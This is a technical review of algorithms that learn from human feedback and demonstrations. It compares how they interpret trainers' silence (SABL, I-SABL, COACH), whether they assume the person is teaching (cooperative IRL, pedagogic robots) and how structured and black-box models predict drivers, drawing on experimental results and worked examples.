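where the words stand for the number of times the action received each response. The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive if the feedback so far suggests that silence means approval, negative if it suggests disapproval, and close to zero if the two silence rates look alike.

The researchers tested both versions with simulated trainers on a 15-by-15 grid. The trainer wanted the learner to reach one of 48 goals and, in some tasks, to avoid one or both of two kinds of obstacle, which made 192 possible tasks. The trainers used the silence rates from the examples above, with ε = 0.05. The figures are the average number of steps before the learner rated the right task most probable, with 95% confidence intervals.

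| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44.4 ± 11.7 | 68.7 ± 20.5 | 76.2 ± 25.4 |
| SABL assuming balanced | 46.7 ± 9.3 | 152.8 ± 27.9 | 190.9 ± 27.3 |
| SABL assuming reward-focused | 67.3 ± 21.1 | 65.0 ± 23.8 | failed in most runs |
| SABL assuming punishment-focused | 65.6 ± 20.6 | failed in most runs | 51.3 ± 17.9 |

With a reward-focused trainer, ignoring silence more than doubled the time the learner needed, and taking silence to mean the opposite of what the trainer meant usually kept the learner from finding the task. I-SABL, which infers the trainer's strategy, did nearly as well as a learner given the right assumption. The intervals are too wide to rule out that inferring the strategy slows learning, especially with a punishment-focused trainer, where I-SABL averaged 76 steps and the learner given the right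 assumption averaged 51.

With the punishment-focused trainer, a learner that assumed the right strategy also needed only 11.1 explicit responses on average, and I-SABL needed 14.8, compared with 37.4 for the learner that assumed balanced feedback. This trainer has less to criticise as the learner improves, and a learner that accounts for the strategy treats the silence as approval.

These simulations favor SABL because the simulated trainers produced their feedback by SABL's own formulas. They show how assuming the wrong silence rates hurts learning, a problem I-SABL can correct by estimating the rates. They don't test whether people follow the formulas.

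### Which strategies people use

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the fullest data on real trainers. In two studies, volunteers trained a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a field. They counted a session as balanced if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones, and defined the other strategies by the same threshold. Of 227 sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. (The conference paper labels these as numbers of participants, but only 105 people completed a session, and many completed several.)

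The volunteers were not typical, because the researchers had recruited some of them from online dog-training communities. In the first study, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. When Loftin and colleagues repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the result reversed. Across four versions of the cartoon character, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced (86%) and only 59 were reward-focused (11%). These counts leave out sessions in which the learner got fewer than half of the situations right. Whether the character was a dog or a robot made no significant difference to the strategies people used. Reward-focused training was more common when the dog yelped at punishment (24% of sessions, against 10% to 14% without the yelp), but the statistical tests did not find a reliable effect.

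Even if most trainers are balanced, a learner that ignores silence can miss useful information. A trainer who ignores 10% of correct actions and 40% of wrong ones counts as balanced because both rates are below the threshold of one half, yet with ε = 0.05 each silence still gives odds of 3.3 to 1 against the action. I-SABL can use this information, and in the simulations with an exactly balanced trainer, it did no worse than SABL.

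Loftin and colleagues also measured how often people gave the wrong response. Among explicit responses, the error rate was 8.5% for the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. At an error rate of 8.5%, praise multiplies the odds that an action was correct by about 11, compared with 19 at an error rate of 5%. Some participants said they had pressed the wrong button or mistimed their response. SABL cannot represent late feedback, so it will credit that feedback to the wrong action.

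### Tests with human trainers

The volunteers' sessions also tested the algorithms. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run in for each point. Trainers stopped when they thought the dog had learned the task or would not get any better.

The first study compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as numbers and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, much as TAMER does, and the other counted silence as zero. SABL learned the correct direction for all twelve points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the numerical learners.

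This is good evidence for treating feedback as a message, but not for interpreting silence. SABL assumed a balanced trainer in this study and so ignored silence too, which means its advantage must have come from other differences. For instance, a learner that averages feedback can favour an action that the trainer praised once by mistake (a score of 1.0) over one that the trainer praised nine times and criticised once (0.8). SABL would strongly prefer the second action, since it has eight more praises than criticisms. SABL also used only the last response to each action, so trainers could correct a slip, whereas the numerical learners added all the responses together. The study did not separate these effects.

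The second study tested the interpretation of silence more directly by comparing I-SABL with SABL, which still assumed a balanced trainer. I-SABL learned all twelve directions in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two did not differ significantly in how quickly they got half or three quarters of the directions right. One would expect this if I-SABL has to learn some directions from explicit feedback before it can work out what silence means. The study was small, with 26 people completing at least one session, and it did not include the numerical learners.

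SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second, although the learner and its assumption were the same. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger share of dog trainers in the second study, who left more of the dog's mistakes unanswered. The session counts fit this explanation, since trainers began with a reward-focused strategy in 64 of 144 sessions in the first study (44%) and 62 of 83 in the second (75%).

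Another experiment shows how hard it is to establish what silence means. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge each move in recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one button for good moves and another for bad ones. On average, people pressed neither button for 30% of moves. The researchers then gave the judgements to a learner that also learned from the game's score. The learner did best when it counted silence as approval, even with judgements from people who had been told that silence would count as disapproval.

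People may habitually stay silent about acceptable moves, and instructions may not easily change this habit. Cederborg and colleagues also suggest that reading silence as approval would have some benefit even if trainers meant nothing by their silence, because the recorded moves were better than random ones. A learner that counted every move as good therefore did better than one that counted every move as bad.

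Their study also casts doubt on SABL's assumption of a single correct action. They compared the human judges with a simulated judge that marked any departure from one reliable way to win as bad. On the two boards, learners with human judgements averaged 462 and 413 points per game, against 444 and 372 with the simulated judge, probably because people approved of several ways to win.

### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

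SABL assumes that each trainer withholds feedback at fixed rates. In the first volunteer study, people kept to one strategy in 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one. Some described adapting their strategy to the dog. One participant rewarded every correct response at first and later rewarded correct responses only at random, ignoring mistakes throughout.

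Such a trainer can mislead a learner that has correctly identified the original strategy. Suppose the learner assumes reward-focused training, and the trainer praises a correct action and then ignores it twice because the dog seems to have learned it. The praise counts 19 to 1 in favour of the action, but the two silences count 38 to 1 against it, so the learner judges the action to be probably wrong.

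In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues found a more basic problem, that even explicit feedback depends on what the learner has been doing. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without stepping on certain squares. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares. Others saw a mediocre dog that avoided them but took a detour, and the rest saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

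Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. People who had previously seen the bad dog gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8, those who had seen the mediocre dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. People rewarded the same step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

According to an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues regard SABL as one of the algorithms that get this wrong. In SABL's formulas, the probability of praise depends only on whether the action is correct, so praise for a mediocre action counts 19 to 1 in favour of its being the right one. If the trainer praises that action five times while the dog is performing badly, it takes five later criticisms to bring the odds back to where they started. No values of ε, μ+ and μ− describe a trainer who praises an action early on and criticises it later,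 so inferring the trainer's strategy, as I-SABL does, cannot fix the misspecified model.

*Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2019) uses a later version of SABL, in which the probability of praise rises smoothly with how much better an action is than the average of all the available actions. This allows for mediocre actions, where the earlier version treated actions as simply right or wrong. But because the baseline is choosing at random rather than what the learner has recently been doing, the model still can't represent a trainer whose standards rise as the learner improves.

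### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a different reading of feedback. Reinforcement learning already has a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour, called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the total expected from behaving as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the worst, V is about 1, and the middle action's advantage, Q − V, is about +1. Once the learner nearly always takes the best, V is about 3, and the middle action's advantage is about −1. By then the best action's advantage has shrunk to about zero. This would explain why trainers give less praise as a learner improves, although they may also just get tired.

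The Mechanical Turk results support this idea only in part. Feedback depended on the learner's past behaviour, but the ratings did not match the advantage closely. The mediocre dog that kept taking its detour had an advantage of about zero, because it was behaving as usual, yet it received clearly negative ratings. The good dog that got worse should have received lower ratings than the mediocre dog, but it did not.

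Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the feedback f as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the learner's behaviour directly:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The numbers θ control how the learner acts, and π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely, and α sets the step size. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps actions from having too much influence just because the learner tries them more often. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If feedback equals the advantage on average, these steps lead towards a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change would improve.

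COACH does not need an estimate of the trainer's silence rates, but it loses the information that SABL gets from silence. It also learns a policy rather than a reward function that would carry over to new environments.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. They ran each one 99 times on a small simulated grid with each of three kinds of feedback:

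- When the feedback was simply the reward for the task, Q-learning did well and TAMER sometimes failed. COACH did badly until the researchers let feedback affect earlier actions as well as the latest one, after which it learned reasonably well but more slowly than Q-learning.
- When each correct action earned praise regardless of past behaviour, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Q-learning did badly because it could collect more praise by never reaching the goal.
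- When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best. TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs, and Q-learning still did badly after 100 rounds in 14%.

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it assumed. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) draws the same conclusion and adds that the kind of feedback may vary between tasks and trainers. The comparison did not include SABL, so it does not show how much worse SABL performs when feedback depends on the learner's progress.

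They also trained a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that required the trainer to build on earlier training. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that suits COACH. The result therefore shows more about what a skilled trainer can do with the algorithm than about how well it would work for the public.

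One of TAMER's failures on the robot came from treating praise as a number. The trainer wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. One reward was less than TAMER predicted for staying still, so the praise lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving. In COACH and SABL, praise always counts in favour of the action.

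*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep reinforcement learning. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that the original COACH does not discount later rewards, so it can settle on the wrong behaviour when a task calls for preferring a small reward soon to a larger one much later. Their version, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback that comes later in a round.

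E-COACH provably converges under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, a score of 1 for correct actions and 0 for wrong ones, and the advantage. It does not have to know which kind it is getting, but it can settle on a local optimum, and the proofs require the trainer to give feedback consistently. For the scores of 1 and 0, the proof relies on a more general condition, that any behaviour that earns the highest total feedback is also the best behaviour for the task. If rounds have a fixed length, a trainer who only criticises mistakes and one who only praises successes both meet this condition, so the learner can aim for the right behaviour without working out what either trainer's silence means.

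## Learners that assume the person is teaching

People often do a task differently when someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook teaching a beginner to cook chicken, who might wash their hands in plain view to make clear that raw meat must not touch other food. A robot that assumes the cook is teaching can infer more from this demonstration than one that assumes the cook is just making dinner. But if the cook is just making dinner, the first robot will infer lessons from actions that the cook chose for no particular reason.

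### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning from a person as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. A robot that knows θ will earn more reward for both of them, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules don't require either.

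In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items of any kind, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects people to ignore it would conclude that θ is below 0.5, probably well below, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same reasoning applies to any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

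This proves that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a task, even to a robot that expects expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert demonstrations with ones designed to teach, on a simulated grid with 500 random reward functions. The robot learned by the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. In one case, the expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, while the demonstration designed to teach visited both areas of high reward. Across all the reward functions, the robot made better plans after the demonstrations designed to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach faster.

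### The literal–pedagogic recursion

If people adapt their behaviour to the robot, the robot can take that into account, people can adapt again, and so on. Milli and Dragan illustrate the first steps with a robot that already knows it may use the pavement and has to find out from one walk whether it may also cross the grass.

1. The literal human, H0, simply walks to the goal. If grass is allowed, they are equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. If it is forbidden, they take the pavement.
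2. The literal robot, R0, assumes that the person is H0. If it starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds, since the pavement is twice as likely in that case.
3. The pedagogic human, H1, wants R0 to get the right answer. If grass is allowed, they always walk on it, because that settles the question.
4. The pedagogic robot, R1, assumes that the person is H1. If it sees the person take the pavement, it is certain that grass is forbidden.

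When H1 teaches R0, R0 draws a weaker conclusion from a walk on the pavement than it could, but the conclusion is still in the right direction. The error is worse when H0 walks in front of R1. If grass is allowed, H0 still takes the pavement half the time for no reason, and when that happens R1 becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

Real teachers do not always pick the most informative action. Ho and colleagues allow for this with the formula

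P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P_R0(reward | demonstration)^α

where the right-hand side is the literal robot's posterior for the true reward, raised to a power α that says how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. If grass is allowed, R0 gives that answer a probability of 1 after a walk on the grass and 1/3 after a walk on the pavement. A teacher with α = 1 therefore takes the grass 75% of the time, and one with α = 3 does so 96% of the time. A robot that assumes α = 1 is only 80% sure, after a walk on the pavement, that grass is forbidden.

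### What the assumption gains when it is true

The recursion can also continue until it settles, with the person's actions and the robot's interpretation of them suited to each other. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, computed such a pair of strategies for a simulated kitchen. They call the robot pragmatic, after the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

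In one scenario, the person wants soup and the robot wrongly believes that they want salad. The person waits on the second turn. Someone who wanted salad and was trying to teach the robot would have added spinach, so the pedagogic robot infers that the person wants soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions keeps its wrong belief, and the meal fails.

Fisac and colleagues measured how often the team cooked the right recipe out of four possible ones. They repeated this for several values of the rationality parameter β and for a person who made no mistakes.

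| Person's reliability | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large unless the person is so erratic that their actions carry little information. But the two columns differ in both the person's behaviour and the robot's assumption, so they do not show how much each contributes to the gain.

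*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to compute these strategies. An earlier method had to consider every rule the person might use to turn a goal into an action. With three possible actions and three recipes as goals, there are 27 such rules at each step. Malik and colleagues noticed that once the robot has a plan for responding to each action, it can work out directly which action would suit a person with a given goal. This cut the computing time for three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

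They also paired each kind of simulated person with each kind of robot, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The figures are the share of meals that were correct.

| Simulated person | Pedagogic robot, expects no mistakes | Pedagogic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
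| Pedagogic, makes mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, makes no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, makes mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour matters far more than the robot's assumption. A literal robot that expected no mistakes did as well with a pedagogic person as either pedagogic robot. The pedagogic assumption helped only among robots that expected mistakes, where it raised success with pedagogic people from 75% to at least 97%. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. A robot with a correct model of a literal person who makes no mistakes should do at least as well with that person as any other robot, but it scored 70% while another scored 74%.

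Malik and colleagues then ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. Overall, people were slightly more successful with the pedagogic robot, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The pedagogic robot was clearly better with five recipes and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", and this may have affected both their ratings and their behaviour. But many said they behaved in much the same way with both, so the literal robot may also have benefited from being taught.

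### Which mistake costs more

A designer seldom knows whether people will teach. Milli and Dragan therefore asked which of the two wrong assumptions does more harm. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when a person of type H works with a robot of type R. They proved that in any game where the two share a payoff,

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

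- R1 is the best possible response to H1, so no other robot, including R0, does better with H1.
- H1 adapts to R0 and does at least as well with it as H0 does.
- R0 is the best possible response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with H0.

It follows that treating a teacher as literal is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. This holds even if the person is not rational, as long as the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. Each robot must also respond perfectly to the type of person it assumes.

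In the ranking, the literal robot's two payoffs lie between the best and the worst payoff of the pedagogic robot. That is a good reason to choose the literal robot if one wants to avoid the worst case, but it does not make the literal robot better on average. Suppose the person is pedagogic with probability p and literal otherwise. The pedagogic robot then has the higher average payoff only if

p [U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)] > (1 − p) [U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)]

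The first bracket is what the learner gains from the pedagogic assumption when the person is teaching, and the second is what it loses when the person is literal. The theorem guarantees that neither is negative but does not determine which is larger.

Malik and colleagues' results for people who make mistakes and robots that expect mistakes follow the ranking exactly, at 97%, 75%, 48% and 41%. Assuming that the person is teaching improves the result by about 22 percentage points when they are and worsens it by about 7.5 when they are literal, so the assumption helps on average if more than about 26% of people teach.

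Other payoffs can reverse the advice. In the grass example, suppose the robot gains 10 points for crossing if grass is allowed, loses 1 if it is forbidden, and gets nothing for going round. R0 always crosses, because even after seeing the person walk on the pavement it still sees a one-third chance that grass is allowed. It averages 4.5 points with either type of person. R1 crosses only if it has seen the person on the grass, and averages 5 points with a teacher and 2.5 with a literal person. R1 therefore scores 0.5 points more than R0 with a teacher but 2 points less with a literal person, so it does better on average only if more than 80% of people teach.

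### A test on people who were trying to teach

To study real demonstrations, Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each colour (orange, purple or cyan) could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the demonstrator's bonus.

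The people showing the task behaved differently from those just doing it. They walked over more of the safe colours and often went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. Ho and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm that did not account for teaching recovered the true reward function better from the showing demonstrations than from the doing ones. This agrees with the second inequality in the ranking, that a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person.

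Milli and Dragan gave the same demonstrations to a literal robot and a pedagogic one. The pedagogic robot used the model from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), with the settings that had best matched the human data. The model assumed that at each step people weighed the points on the grid against how much a move would raise a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Each robot then guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one.

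As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant. The data therefore show no sign of the gain that the pedagogic assumption is supposed to bring. If that gain is zero or negative, the pedagogic robot is not the better choice at any value of p.

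In simulations where people taught exactly as the model assumes, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot, so the real teachers must have departed from the model. Milli and Dragan first checked whether some of them had not been teaching at all. The pedagogic model described 70.0% of the people who were meant to be teaching better than the literal model did, and the literal model described the other 30% better. Among people who were just doing the task, the literal model described 89.7% better. In a simulated population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

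Milli and Dragan also modelled the possibility that each person teaches only some of the time. In this version, the person chooses each move according to the pedagogic model with probability α, and according to the literal model otherwise. (This α is not the exponent in the earlier formula.) The best single value for all the teachers was 0.5, and the pedagogic robot was still 97% accurate with it. With a separate value for each person, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

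Such mixtures explain only part of the gap, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal one. Giving the pedagogic robot the mixture as its human model did not help, even though the mixture predicted people's moves far better. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot was less sensitive to these departures.

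In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, people taught in a way that the model did not predict. People moved to one of three goals on a small grid, and some of them had to show a partner which goal held the reward. For the goal in the far corner, the model predicted no difference between the people who were showing and those who were not. But the people who were showing took a swerving path in an average of 0.83 of their three trials, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that they swerved to signal that they were heading straight for the corner.

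Even two perfectly rational players can use different rules for what a signal means. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite rule works equally well if both follow it. A robot that correctly assumes the person is teaching can therefore still misinterpret them if it expects the wrong rule.

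### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example of how a model could predict people better without helping the robot. It is easier to follow with a cook in place of their symbols. The cook makes soup three times and salad six times, and the robot sees only which tool the cook picks up first.

| Goal | Pot | Knife | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (3 times) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
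| Salad (6 times) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In both models, a cook making soup takes the pot two thirds of the time and the knife one third. In model A, a cook making salad takes the knife one third of the time and the bowl two thirds, which matches the data exactly. Model B reverses these two salad figures. The probability of all nine choices is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ under model A and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ under model B, so the choices are four times as probable under model A.

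Now suppose the robot has to infer the meal from the tool, starting with even odds. The pot and the bowl each identify the meal under both models. After the knife, model A gives soup and salad equal probability, and model B gives salad two thirds. The cook took the knife once for soup and twice for salad, so the robot assigns the true meals a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125, with model A, and (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, with model B. Model B is therefore better at inferring the meal, even though it predicts the cook's behaviour worse. (The paper prints the exponent in model B's calculation as 3, which contradicts its own data and would reverse the result.)

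The example depends on the robot's prior. The robot starts with even odds, although the cook made salad twice as often as soup, and model B's error happens to compensate for this. If the robot started with a probability of two thirds for salad, model A would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and model B would score 16/125, or 0.128. Model A, the better predictor, would then also be better at inferring the meal.

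More generally, when every available model is somewhat wrong, the one that best predicts a person's actions may not be the one that best infers their goals. Under Bayes' rule, an action is evidence about the goal only if its probability differs from one goal to another. A model can predict much better because it captures habits that are the same for every goal, such as reaching with the right hand, but these reveal nothing about what the person wants. Milli and Dragan note that one could choose the model that infers known goals best instead of the one that predicts best, but this is harder to compute.

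### Replies and newer work

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply that control matters as well as robustness to a wrong human model. They argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to their actions.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the person and the robot will add one each. Shape A needs both of these at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wants A always does this and someone who wants B does it half the time. If b is the probability it gave to A beforehand, its new probability is

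2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. The robot then puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put the first block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side and also completed B, so someone who wants A cannot get it.

A pedagogic robot expects people who want B to start with the block on top, because that cannot be mistaken for a step towards A. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for A, no matter how unlikely it thought A was beforehand, so the person can always get the shape they want.

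This only works if people use the signal. Someone who wants B but isn't thinking about the robot will put the first block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then wrongly build A. Suppose that 20% of people want A and both robots are given this figure. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. The pedagogic robot is always right with people who teach but right only 60% of the time with people who don't, so it does better overall if more than half of people teach. If only 1% of people wanted A, about 98% of people would have to teach for the pedagogic robot to do better.

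So the reply does not overturn Milli and Dragan's result, but it identifies a problem that an average can hide. The literal robot's failures all affect people with unusual wishes, who cannot correct it. With the pedagogic robot, anyone who learns the signal can avoid the failure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their argument with proofs and simulations but did not test whether people learn the signal.

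The person and the assistant need not fix the signals in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods that let each of them learn a nearly optimal strategy through repeated interaction. Work on larger problems has made simpler assumptions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) models a person whose actions depend only on the goal and the current situation, not on what happened earlier, so this person cannot adjust their teaching to what the assistant has already understood.

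A robot could also try to find out which kind of person it is dealing with. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three language models from 2025, which had to build block structures from written instructions. One speaker, Pia, left out a colour or number only when the context made it clear. The other, Lisa, left out just as many details, but the obvious guess was wrong for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. A model gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question it asked. A model that noticed the difference between the speakers should have guessed the missing details when Pia was speaking and asked about them when Lisa was.

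None of the three models did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia an average of 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked them 8.5 and 9.5. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and built only 73.1% of the structures correctly. Yet in a separate test, all three models reported less confidence after Lisa's incomplete instructions than after Pia's, though for Claude the difference was only 0.1 on a four-point scale. Bila and colleagues conclude that the models could detect an unreliable speaker but did not act on it. The task involves instructions rather than demonstrations, but a robot that tried to switch between literal and pedagogic assumptions would also need to act on what it detected about the person.

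Milli and Dragan suggested keeping the robot simple and helping people to teach it. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) offers some support for helping the teacher, although its learner is not simple. The learner tracks what the teacher believes about it and gives feedback designed to correct mistaken beliefs. People gave this learner more informative lessons and rated its feedback the most useful, but there was no significant difference in how many unnecessary examples they showed it.

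## Learners that assume little about the person

The learners described so far all start with a theory of how people act, whereas an agnostic learner tries to learn one from data. How well this can work depends on what the learner is for. A self-driving car changing lanes has to predict what the driver behind will do, which it can do without knowing what the driver wants. Even perfect predictions of a person's behavior would not be enough for an assistant acting on their behalf, because it has to know what they want.

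### Predicting a driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared structured and flexible models of a driver in a simulation in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction). A robot car starts ahead of a human driver on a three-lane road, with two trucks further on blocking the middle and right lanes. The robot does best by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If it lets the human pass first, it loses time.

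The human driver is also simulated. It plans five steps ahead, is given the robot's upcoming actions, and weighs five goals: keeping away from the other car, keeping to the middle of a lane, making progress, moving smoothly and staying on the road. The structured learner assumes exactly this kind of driver, so it only has to estimate the five weights, using inverse reinforcement learning.

The black-box learners assume nothing about goals. They train a neural network to predict the driver's next moves from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan. Swamy and colleagues gave the network three kinds of data:

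- Off-policy data came from a robot that drove past the human at constant speed.
- On-policy data came from the robot's own attempts. It drove using the network's predictions, added the results to the data, retrained the network and drove again.
- Idealised exploration added records of the human responding to a robot that already drove optimally. A real robot would not have these, although records of people driving around each other might sometimes do instead.

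On-policy data matter because prediction errors compound. If the network errs at rate ε on familiar data, its errors over T steps of driving can grow in proportion to εT², since each wrong prediction can take the robot into situations the data did not cover.

Both the structured learner and the networks use their predictions of the human to plan the robot's route. Swamy and colleagues also tried a model-free learner, which repeats actions that have earned it reward and makes no predictions about the human.

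Before the comparison, the structured learner and the networks were trained on records of the human driving alone. The structured learner was ahead from the start of the comparison, without further data. Records of someone driving alone don't show how they react to other cars, but the structured model includes a preference for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the human would slow down for a merging robot. The network's training data had no examples of reactions, so it predicted none, and its robot waited for the human to pass.

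More data did not solve this problem for most of the networks. The robot never cut in during the off-policy data, so the data showed only mild human reactions. On-policy learning also failed, because a robot that never tries to merge in front of the human collects no data on how the human would respond. Only the network with idealised exploration roughly matched the structured learner's reward, but it needed about ten times as much data, and its robot still waited, on average, for the human to pass. The model-free learner performed far worse than the others despite using several orders of magnitude more data.

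This is a best case for the structured learner, because its model of the human was exactly right. Swamy and colleagues also concede that its head start was partly luck, because the records of solitary driving happened to leave the collision-avoidance weight above zero. If that weight had started at zero and the later data had shown no reactions, the structured learner would have got stuck behind the human too.

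### Drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated driver in eight ways to test what happens when the structured model is wrong. The structured learner kept its original assumptions throughout.

| Altered driver | What changes |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in the blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of a lane as soon as the robot angles towards it |
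| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Non-isotropic distance | Minds a car in the same lane more than one alongside |
| Bounded controls | Accelerates and turns half as sharply |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in the blind spot |
| Panicking | Drives slowly, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot |

The structured learner again did better at first with every driver. With enough data, the black-box learner caught up in most cases but never overtook the structured learner, even with idealised exploration wherever possible.

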